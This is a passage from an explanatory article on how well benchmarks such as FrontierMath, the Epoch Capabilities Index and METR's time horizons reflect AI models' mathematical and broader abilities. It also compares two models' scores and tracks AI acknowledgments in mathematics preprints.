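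Litt thought that a person who did as well as the models on FrontierMath would probably be a very successful researcher, but in January the models were not. So interpreting a model's score like a person's was also misleading on FrontierMath, a test much closer to research than the IMO.

Epoch AI then turned to unsolved problems, beginning in January 2026 with a collection that professionals had seriously tried and failed to solve. A program had to be able to check the answers, so most of the problems ask for an example of some object. Hardly any interesting questions in parts of algebraic geometry have that form. FrontierMath Erdős, announced in September, removes much of this restriction by letting a system submit a whole proof instead of a number or an example. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose its 68 problems, which are all stated in Lean, and a system has to prove or disprove each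 one within a fixed budget.

The fixed list and budget also address Willison's complaint about OpenAI. If a system solves 7 of the 68 problems, everyone can see the other 61. But the test can't rank those 61 by difficulty. Some open problems are hard, and some are open only because few people have tried them. Litt calls the second kind "attention-bottlenecked" and points out that people often can't tell the two apart until somebody finds a solution. In the contests, hundreds of students try every problem on the same day, which no research benchmark can replicate.

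A cruder measure is how many mathematicians use AI in their work. Epoch AI found that 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in April 2026 and 25% in August, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Mathematicians may not mention every use, and acknowledgments give little indication of how hard the AI's part was. But the rise came in the same months as the first major results, and the data include ordinary papers that no company selected for an announcement.

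### Reasoning outside mathematics

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and calculates separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. These were the figures it gave for two leading models in September 2026:

| Model | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Below 170 | 167 |

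Astra's mathematics score was a record, but Fable was better at software, so a buyer who chose a programming model by its mathematics score would have got a very good model but not the best one. This difference between the two companies is not new. Epoch AI had reported in May that most generations of Claude did better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their general scores would suggest, although the gap in mathematics seemed to be closing. The mathematics index also covers more than the contests.

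Contest results predict performance much less well on tasks further from mathematics. In METR's 2025 comparison, time horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen or at a web page's code were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for mathematics and software. A model that could handle an hour of contest mathematics could manage perhaps a minute of computer use. Computer use improved at a similar rate, so it was about two years behind. Self-driving improved more slowly. Tesla's system took about 20 months to double its horizon, compared with 3 months for models on the mock AIME, or a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 16.

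METR suspects that benchmarks generally overstate AI ability, because tasks that are easy to run and mark are also easy to train on. Contest problems are an extreme case of such tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that even a long time horizon is closer to what a new hire can do than to what a professional who knows the job can do, and much of a job's difficulty lies in knowing what the employer wants.
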